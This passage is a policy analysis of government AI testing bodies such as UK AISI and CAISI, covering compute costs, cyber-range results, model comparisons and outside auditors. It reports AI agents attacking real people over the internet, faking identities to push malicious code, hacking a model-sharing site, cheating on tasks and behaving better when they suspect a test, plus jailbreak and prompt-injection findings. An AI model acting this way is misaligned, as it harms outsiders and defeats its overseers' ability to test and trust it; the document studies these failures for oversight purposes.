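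UK AISI's analysis used 78 cyber tasks. Ten attempts at each task, at 50 million tokens per attempt, would use 39 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is $39,000 for one model, compared with $1,950 at the lower limit. Testing two models a month this way would cost CAISI about $936,000 a year. IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs allots about 7 percent of the budget to computing. The same share of CAISI's $10 million appropriation would be $700,000. Real costs could be much lower, because successful attempts end early and developers may provide the computing for free, but these figures cover only one set of tests in one field.

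UK AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports how performance changes between them. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones. If these predictions prove reliable, they could help poorer institutes more than a modest increase in funding would. For now, a score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

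### Who has the computers

Having its own computers gives a testing body extra capacity and helps it keep its tests secret. When testers use a closed model through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see their questions and could prepare its next model for them. Classified tests can't run on an ordinary commercial service. To keep its tests secret, a testing body needs secure machines and a developer willing to put the model on them.

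According to Gardhouse and colleagues, UK AISI is in the best position, with dedicated and priority access to Britain's national supercomputing resources. This access helps explain how it can study 50-million-token budgets.

CAISI's computing capacity is hard to judge from its public budget. NIST's 2027 request for the center includes about $3.7 million for equipment, communications and utilities, which probably covers some computing. The Department of Energy has far more to offer. Transformer notes that the department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI there. CAISI might not need to move if the department would lend it computing time, but it might have to wait for that time, which is a problem when a developer has set a release date.

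The EU AI Office has the least certain arrangements. Gardhouse and colleagues found that its strategy for obtaining computing power was unclear and that the AI Act gives no clear guidance on this. Renting from a commercial cloud provider would be the quickest solution, but it could be a security problem when tests involve sensitive data or a powerful model without safeguards. Some large cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, so the office could end up renting computers from a company it was investigating.

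## What government testers have found

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, and that they had succeeded in every attempt they finished.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

UK AISI used to measure hacking ability with public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an attacker must retrieve a protected piece of data. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems and poorly represented defenders who watch for an attack. The institute therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must work through step by step.

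One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version was also the first model to beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute concluded the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

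In the earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak path for the model to find. The new range, Zero Energy, has no planted path. The question, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was whether a model could discover its own way through a company network that security experts had reviewed. The institute spent five months building the range with a security firm, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave these results:

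| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed more than 78 percent of the time under the same conditions.

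AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes three ways those conditions favored the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network, although a real security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended.

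The setup error is the most problematic of the three because the test was meant to measure whether a model could get through a well-secured network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't fully explain the result, since that model never succeeded. Repeating the test without the error would show how much it mattered.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have missed anything here. It had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model two weeks earlier. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. UK AISI said its results supported the rating, though a test on a single simulated network is better evidence for the second ability than for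 the first. Outside confirmation is still useful because a company can benefit from alarming claims about its product as well as reassuring ones.

After the test, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience. UK AISI also needs a harder range, because the success rate on Zero Energy has already reached 100 percent, though it can still compare future models there by time and cost. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard.

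Irregular, a private security company, tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, and its results are more useful in this respect. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Irregular and UK AISI both found a large jump between the two models, but Irregular's challenges vary in difficulty, so they can also measure the next jump. Zero Energy better represents a complete attack, in which a model has to find its own targets and recover from its own mistakes.

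### A test that reached real people

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed 122 runs in which several models attempted one capture-the-flag challenge. In 10 of them, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

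Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of Mythos 5's 43, or 21 percent. If the two counts use the same definition, the other models overstepped in only one of their 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (putting malicious code into software that other people will use). It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

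UK AISI acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was normal for its cyber tests at the time, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It no longer allows internet access by default, and AISI (2026) describes extensive work on containing and monitoring the agents the institute tests.

This was a serious mistake for a public body to make with a dangerous model, but private testers have made similar ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. An outside partner built all four tests and told Claude that the simulation had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

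Anthropic also had trouble finding these cases. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed one from January, which the company discovered in August while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Even a company with far more staff than UK AISI can overlook a serious incident in its own records until an outsider asks for them.

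UK AISI went on to study its accident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge in simulation and examined Mythos 5's actions and reasoning. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

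In September the institute reported similar behavior in GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of simulations, creating fake identities and adding malicious code to imitation open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). OpenAI had described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. That comparison can be accurate, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still often behave badly in a hard test. But someone who read only OpenAI's comparison would probably have thought the model safer than it was.

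### Weaknesses in safeguards

UK AISI and CAISI have also found flaws that companies missed in their own products. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

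Anthropic published a similar account that month. It had let CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of the filters it uses to block dangerous requests, and it credited them with finding weaknesses. One was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching the gap.

These findings are less striking than showing that a model can break into a hardened network, but they are probably better evidence of the testers' technical skill. The companies had security teams, knew how their products worked and had strong reasons to find the flaws first. We also know that the findings led to changes, which is rarely clear from a published test score. The main weakness of this evidence is that the companies chose what to disclose, and a company has little reason to publicize a flaw that it decided not to fix. The UK AISI findings that OpenAI and Anthropic listed in some of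 their 2026 model documents have the same weakness.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, gives a broader picture, based on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Until then, the institute had mostly shared its results inside government and with companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The report measures how long the institute's red team needs to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and the level of protection varied between companies.

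Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard is more informative than reporting whether it failed, because all the systems would get the same pass-or-fail result. But several hours is not long for a determined attacker, who only has to find a universal jailbreak once and can then use it until the company notices. The measurement also depends on one team's skill. The safeguards improved by more than 40-fold if UK AISI's red team got better between the two tests, and by less if the team was less familiar with the newer product.

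### CAISI and the DeepSeek models

CAISI's best-known published work is on Chinese models, especially those from DeepSeek. In its first evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that security flaws and censorship could pose risks to developers, consumers and national security. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those that used American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their task. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

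One objection to this kind of comparison is that it treats the two sides unequally. When CAISI runs a DeepSeek open-weight model on its own machines, the model lacks any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, whereas a closed American model usually comes with its developer's filters. The comparison is fair for a company that downloads DeepSeek's model and adds no protection, but less so for someone choosing between DeepSeek's chatbot and an American one.

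CAISI has a conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department wants it to assess foreign rivals and to protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad. A reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would publish a result that favored a Chinese company.

In May 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI also called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

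CAISI's main finding was that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures were more flattering, putting V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 show where the disagreement comes from.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
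| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | software | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | −17 |

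V4 is slightly ahead on average on the first six benchmarks but about 16 points behind on the other three. Two of those three, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public. PortBench is CAISI's own test, in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language.

One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained its model on public tests, deliberately or not, but the pattern doesn't prove that it did. V4 may be worse at the skills those three tests measure, and CAISI estimated its hacking score from only some of the tasks. Either way, DeepSeek's own report was incomplete, and it took a tester with unpublished questions to show that.

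CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. So if V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 75 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

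This is a sensible way to compare models that have taken different tests, but it reduces each model's ability to a single number. That describes V4 poorly, because it is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. The result also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, two of which (hacking and abstract reasoning) have only one test each among the nine in the table. If it applied that rule to these nine tests, the three on which V4 did badly made up half of the total. If each test counted equally, they would make up a third, and the lag would probably be shorter.

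CAISI anticipated some of these objections. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out a mistake in how it ran the model. It gave all the models the same software and the same token limits.

Those token limits may be the weakest part of the design. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per task for PortBench and the hacking test. That seems low beside the 50 million tokens at which UK AISI found much higher scores on cyber tasks, though the two units aren't directly comparable. Equal limits make a comparison fairer but not necessarily accurate, because some models gain more from extra tokens than others. A higher limit could have widened or narrowed the gap.

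UK AISI measured this lag for cyber abilities alone and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures don't contradict CAISI's estimate of eight months, which covers five fields, but a minister who saw only one institute's estimate could misjudge how much time a country has to prepare. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether future open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

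### Many testers, one model

CAISI later assessed newer models from Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu AI. NIST lists work on GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and GLM-5.3, released on August 14. Because Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, other testers could examine it without asking the company.

SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported Z.ai's claims that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of real security flaws, and found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The company rated 1,097 of these as medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The model did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

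Japan's AI Safety Institute tested a narrower ability, writing code that exploits a known flaw, and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at this as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular also tested the model and had some success getting it to carry out multi-stage attacks. In other tests, Irregular found GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions, which Pogorelec (2026) treats as the main finding in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

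Japan's result supports Z.ai's claim that the model had improved a lot. Irregular's result is a reason to read the transcripts before trusting any score. None of these testers had to match Z.ai's workforce to learn something useful, and a government that couldn't afford to run such tests could have learned a fair amount from the others' results. Dividing up the work this way is harder for closed models, because each tester needs the developer's permission.

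### Shared software and unseen questions

UK AISI may have helped other testers most with Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to use in attempting them, and a way to score the results. Inspect connects to different companies' models, so a test written for one model works on another with little extra effort. It also runs many attempts at once and records every step.

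CAISI ran the agent tasks in its DeepSeek evaluation with Inspect and its built-in "ReAct" agent, which has the model reason about what to do, use a tool, read the result and repeat. Using a British government tool saved the US government center some engineering work, and outsiders can check the tool's code for faults. In June 2026 AISI also began releasing other parts of the software behind its evaluations.

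When institutes share software, a fault in it can affect all their results in the same way, making their agreement look more reassuring than it should. CAISI and UK AISI could reduce this risk by occasionally repeating an important test with different software.

Test questions, by contrast, lose value when testers share them. On July 27, 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. It should have an advantage over public benchmarks similar to PortBench's, though NIST will have to keep replacing the data if it tests closed models through the companies' own servers.

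Keeping test questions private doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. NIST has argued that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to draw conclusions from scores, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4. Without a statistical model, it is hard to know whether a five-point difference between two AI models reflects ability or luck.

### Knowledge that companies lack

Governments know things about weapons and attacks that companies and nonprofits mostly don't. If a model gives a correct but general answer about a dangerous chemical, an ordinary chemist can check the chemistry. A government weapons scientist may also know which step real weapons programs have failed at, and so whether the answer would have helped with it. The UK government says the NCSC and defense science agencies work closely with UK AISI.

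It's hard to judge from public evidence how much classified knowledge adds to government testing. According to techUK's summary, UK AISI's published findings on chemistry and biology include that models' knowledge goes well beyond PhD level and that agents are increasingly useful for biological design. A university or a company could have made either finding without classified knowledge. Governments probably can't publish the findings that depend on it, so outsiders have to take their quality on trust.

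There is more public evidence in cybersecurity, where the NCSC helped make the Zero Energy range realistic. Even there, UK AISI needed a private firm to build the range, and Irregular has shown that a company can produce serious cyber tests without a government's help. The NCSC's influence is harder to replace, because more companies will probably listen if Britain's cyber defense agency tells them to reassess their security than if Irregular or OpenAI does.

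UK AISI can also compare competing companies' products, which the companies' own engineers can rarely do before release. In the July incident, it compared Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same challenge and saw that one overstepped much more often. Private evaluators can make such comparisons too, but they usually depend on the companies for both business and access.

### Models that suspect a test

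Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. This is harmless if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, a property that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls evaluation invariance. If its behavior changes, a test shows only how the model behaves when it recognizes that it is being tested.

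Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audits, counting only cases in which signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic didn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

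A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When a line at the start of the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

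These numbers can be combined to show how badly a test could mislead. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *t* its rate of cheating in those runs and *r* its rate when it suspects nothing. The tester observes

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

If *t* is 7 percent, *r* is 34 percent and *a* is 96 percent, the observed rate is about 8 percent, although the model would cheat in 34 percent of cases in which it suspected nothing. Even a perfectly executed test would then understate the problem by a factor of about four. This is only an illustration, because the 96 percent comes from a different model and test, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not act on it.

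More runs don't help much. Normally, 300 runs in a row without a failure are enough to show that failures happen less than about once in 100 runs. If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, a tester needs about 7,500 runs to get 300 in which it doesn't. Those 300 also won't be typical, because they will mostly be the ones that least resembled a test.

More staff could help by building more realistic tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Good engineers can fix many of these clues, but each new generation of models may notice subtler ones. OpenAI has thousands of employees and still reports that its newer models can often tell when it is testing them.

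Evaluation awareness affects some tests much more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't have broken into Zero Energy just by guessing that it was in a test, so its success is good evidence of ability even if it did guess. A failure is more ambiguous, since a model might hold back on purpose. Tests of honesty and restraint are affected most, because a model can pass them by behaving well only during the test.

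Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is a simulation. Mythos 5 often made that judgment for poor reasons, and in July it mistook a real situation for a simulation.

Testers can also study how models behave outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, when a model has less reason to suspect an evaluation. Governments could learn a lot from the records of this monitoring, but hiring more evaluators would not give UK AISI or CAISI the right to see them.

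Monitoring relies partly on models writing down their reasoning, but UK AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so and are getting better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. Future models might therefore suspect they are being tested as much as Mythos 5.2 did but mention it less often.

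## Expertise borrowed from outside government

Government testers already rely on people they don't employ. For example, UK AISI built its hardest cyber range with a private security firm, and CAISI developed DualChem with Scale AI. Borrowing experts lets an agency avoid pay limits and slow hiring, but some of these experts depend on the companies they are supposed to check.

| Source of expertise | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who controls the result | Who can check it |
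|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another agency or a national laboratory | the agencies involved | usually the agency that wants the work done | the government | the agencies involved |
| Academic on loan | the agency | the agency, the university or both | the agency | the agency's own staff |
| Contractor | the agency | the agency | depends on the contract | the agency, if it gets the data |
| Joint research with a company | the agency and the company | each side covers its own costs | depends on the agreement | the two partners |
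| Nonprofit invited by a developer | the developer | donors, plus free use of the developer's models | the nonprofit, but the developer can redact | mostly the developer |
| Licensed auditor (draft US bill) | the developer, from firms CAISI has licensed | the developer | CAISI receives the report | CAISI |

### Help from other public bodies

Other agencies usually have the fewest conflicts of interest because they don't sell AI models. They also know things that companies don't. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, or the Department of Homeland Security.

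But these agencies are busy, and someone has to pay for their time. Under the Economy Act, one federal agency can buy services from another. IFP suggests that other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI this way, and that partner agencies could lend CAISI staff for free. IFP considers these stopgaps and says they wouldn't be enough even for its $26 million version of the center.

The draft Great American AI Act would create a more permanent arrangement. The Energy Department and NIST would run a program in which national laboratories, other public bodies and companies test AI systems together, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. The program would have to pay for the laboratories' resources unless the Commerce Secretary waived the charge. Without a waiver, CAISI's current budget probably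 wouldn't cover much use of them.

The draft would also require contractors, consultants and temporary fellows to certify, before doing AI work for an agency, that they won't perform "inherently governmental functions", such as making binding decisions. The head of the agency would have to certify this too. A professor on loan could attack a model and write up the results, but an official would have to decide what to do about them. The rule is sensible, but it works well only if the official understands the results.

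The EU has gone further in bringing in outside scientists. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that it appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel in June. The AI Act lets the panel alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Developers don't choose or pay the members. If each expert gave one day a week, the panel would add the equivalent of 12 full-time people, which would be a lot for an office that struggles to recruit technical staff.

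### How Scale and CAISI made DualChem

DualChem came out of a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory and a company do research together. The partners announced it in February 2025. FedScoop reports that Scale brought experience in building evaluations, while the government brought knowledge of the risks and the ability to bring people together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then assembled the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them.

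Under federal law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but can't give money to its partner. Scale therefore presumably covered its own costs, an attractive arrangement for a center with a $10 million appropriation. Scale had a commercial reason to take part. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, called DualChem a possible "blueprint" and said Scale could easily build more tests like it in any field the government cares about.

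The standard legal terms for these agreements mainly cover inventions, so ownership of the 600 questions depends on what Scale and CAISI negotiated. This matters because CAISI may want to use the questions on an unreleased model, or change them after finding a mistake. Fenkell said the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. To do that properly, it needs the questions and the models' answers as well as the scores.

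Scale has kept the questions private so developers can't train on them. As a result, outside chemists can't check whether a question is ambiguous or an answer key is wrong. CAISI can do so if it has the questions and a good enough chemist.

A further problem arose in June 2025, when Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale, the company building a government test for such models. There is no public evidence that this affected DualChem, but the test is only reliable for Meta's models if Scale keeps the questions from Meta. An agency should be able to revisit an agreement when its partner's ownership changes this much.

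It's also unclear how well DualChem measures danger. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a test of dangerous capabilities should measure what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, such as by removing a bottleneck or reducing the expertise an attack requires. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much help a novice could get from a model, but the published scores show how often models answer correctly. To measure the help directly, researchers would have to compare novices who use a model with similar novices who use only a search engine.

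The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose a synthesis has ten steps and the model gets each one right 67 percent of the time, the best models' overall accuracy on DualChem. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is

0.67¹⁰ ≈ 2 percent.

A novice might do much better than this by asking again after a failure, or worse by misunderstanding a correct answer.

Developers can use DualChem's findings about safeguards whether or not anyone has measured how much models help novices. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when they rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such relationship.

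DualChem came out about 20 months after the partnership was announced. Other tests may take less time now that Scale and CAISI have done one, but DualChem is weak evidence that private partners are fast.

### Buying expertise takes expertise

Agencies can also hire contractors for specific work, but they have to know what to ask for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how five agencies, including NIST's parent department, buy AI. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials from all five said limited access to experts was a problem. Some said they needed experts to define what they wanted and judge companies' proposals.

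Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing between bidders for a system to speed up benefit decisions. The cybersecurity agency CISA had too few data scientists and security specialists to oversee a vendor it had hired, which delayed the agency's work. The military's Maven program began without well-defined requirements, and officials found they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

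These agencies were mostly buying AI for their own use, and GAO warns that the 13 purchases it studied in depth aren't a representative sample. A testing body would face similar problems if it bought evaluations. It would need to know, for example, whether a bidder planned to give an agent enough tokens, or whether the bidder's chemistry questions were too easy. CAISI is probably better at judging such bids than most agencies because it employs specialists. But NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet, so CAISI can't require a contractor to follow an accepted standard.

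An inexperienced buyer can also forget to secure the right to use what it has paid for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't share the output of its damage-assessment model with other agencies because it hadn't obtained certain data rights. A testing body that made this mistake might receive a contractor's summary but not the test transcripts. It then couldn't check whether the model had cheated, or rerun the test with another contractor.

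Contracts can also be slow to award. Senior Veterans Affairs officials said some take two years, by which time the models that prompted the contract would be obsolete. A testing body can avoid some of this delay by arranging a general contract in advance and ordering individual tests under it. GAO also found that agencies weren't systematically recording what they had learned from buying AI, and the four it told to start doing so agreed.

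Contractors therefore work best as an addition to a competent team. NIST plans to spend a large part of its requested increase for CAISI on outside help and will need some of the new staff to supervise that spending.

### A nonprofit inside OpenAI

Nonprofit evaluators can be very skilled, but the developer often decides what they see. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

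Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the investigation covered seven specific questions. They couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the high-level scope and terms of the work. It also commented on drafts, and METR made some changes to emphasis and tone in response.

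METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. That is more than half of the roughly $700,000 CAISI could spend on computing in a year at IFP's rates. Few nonprofits or small agencies could afford many investigations on this scale without help.

METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and that this had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI controlled the redactions and METR's future access.

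OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with METR's investigators and invited them back twice to fill gaps. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. But METR still has to consider whether OpenAI will invite it again. If a government paid METR itself and used legal powers to set the questions and obtain the records, it could remove much of this pressure and use METR's skills without needing OpenAI's approval.

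### Required auditors, optional advice

Licensed auditors are a more formal version of this arrangement. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, CAISI would license the auditors, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). The draft calls them independent verification organizations (IVOs).

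The scheme would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Each would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its models, then hire a licensed auditor to check whether it followed the framework and whether the framework was good enough. The auditor would get sufficient access to company materials and send its reports to CAISI, which could revoke the auditor's license for serious failures of independence, obsolete methods or rule violations.

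Transformer notes that companies would have to hire an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. If the auditor finds that a company has broken its own framework, it can still refer the case to the attorney general, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The auditor's advice has much less force if it thinks the framework itself is too weak. A company could keep a rule that its auditor considers inadequate, follow it perfectly, and perhaps face only criticism. CAISI would know about the disagreement, but the summary describes no clear power for it to order a change.

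The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. Transformer reports that the bill's limits on state AI laws were too broad for most Democrats, though its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Meanwhile, states have started their own schemes.

In July, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028 for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and that a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days.

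California's SB 813, signed in September, sets up a voluntary scheme for auditing AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, the state must develop criteria for recognizing auditors, but no developer has to hire one. Auditors may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a past audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, so companies may still want an audit.

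A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from offering audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The Great American AI Act, if passed as drafted, would override for three years state laws aimed specifically at AI development, which could include the Illinois audit requirement.

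### Would private auditors do better?

The best argument for private auditors is that they can hire people the government can't. They can pay senior researchers more than CAISI's salary limit allows, as METR already does. They can also hire a Brazilian researcher whom CAISI would have to turn away, and fill posts without waiting for Congress to pass a budget.

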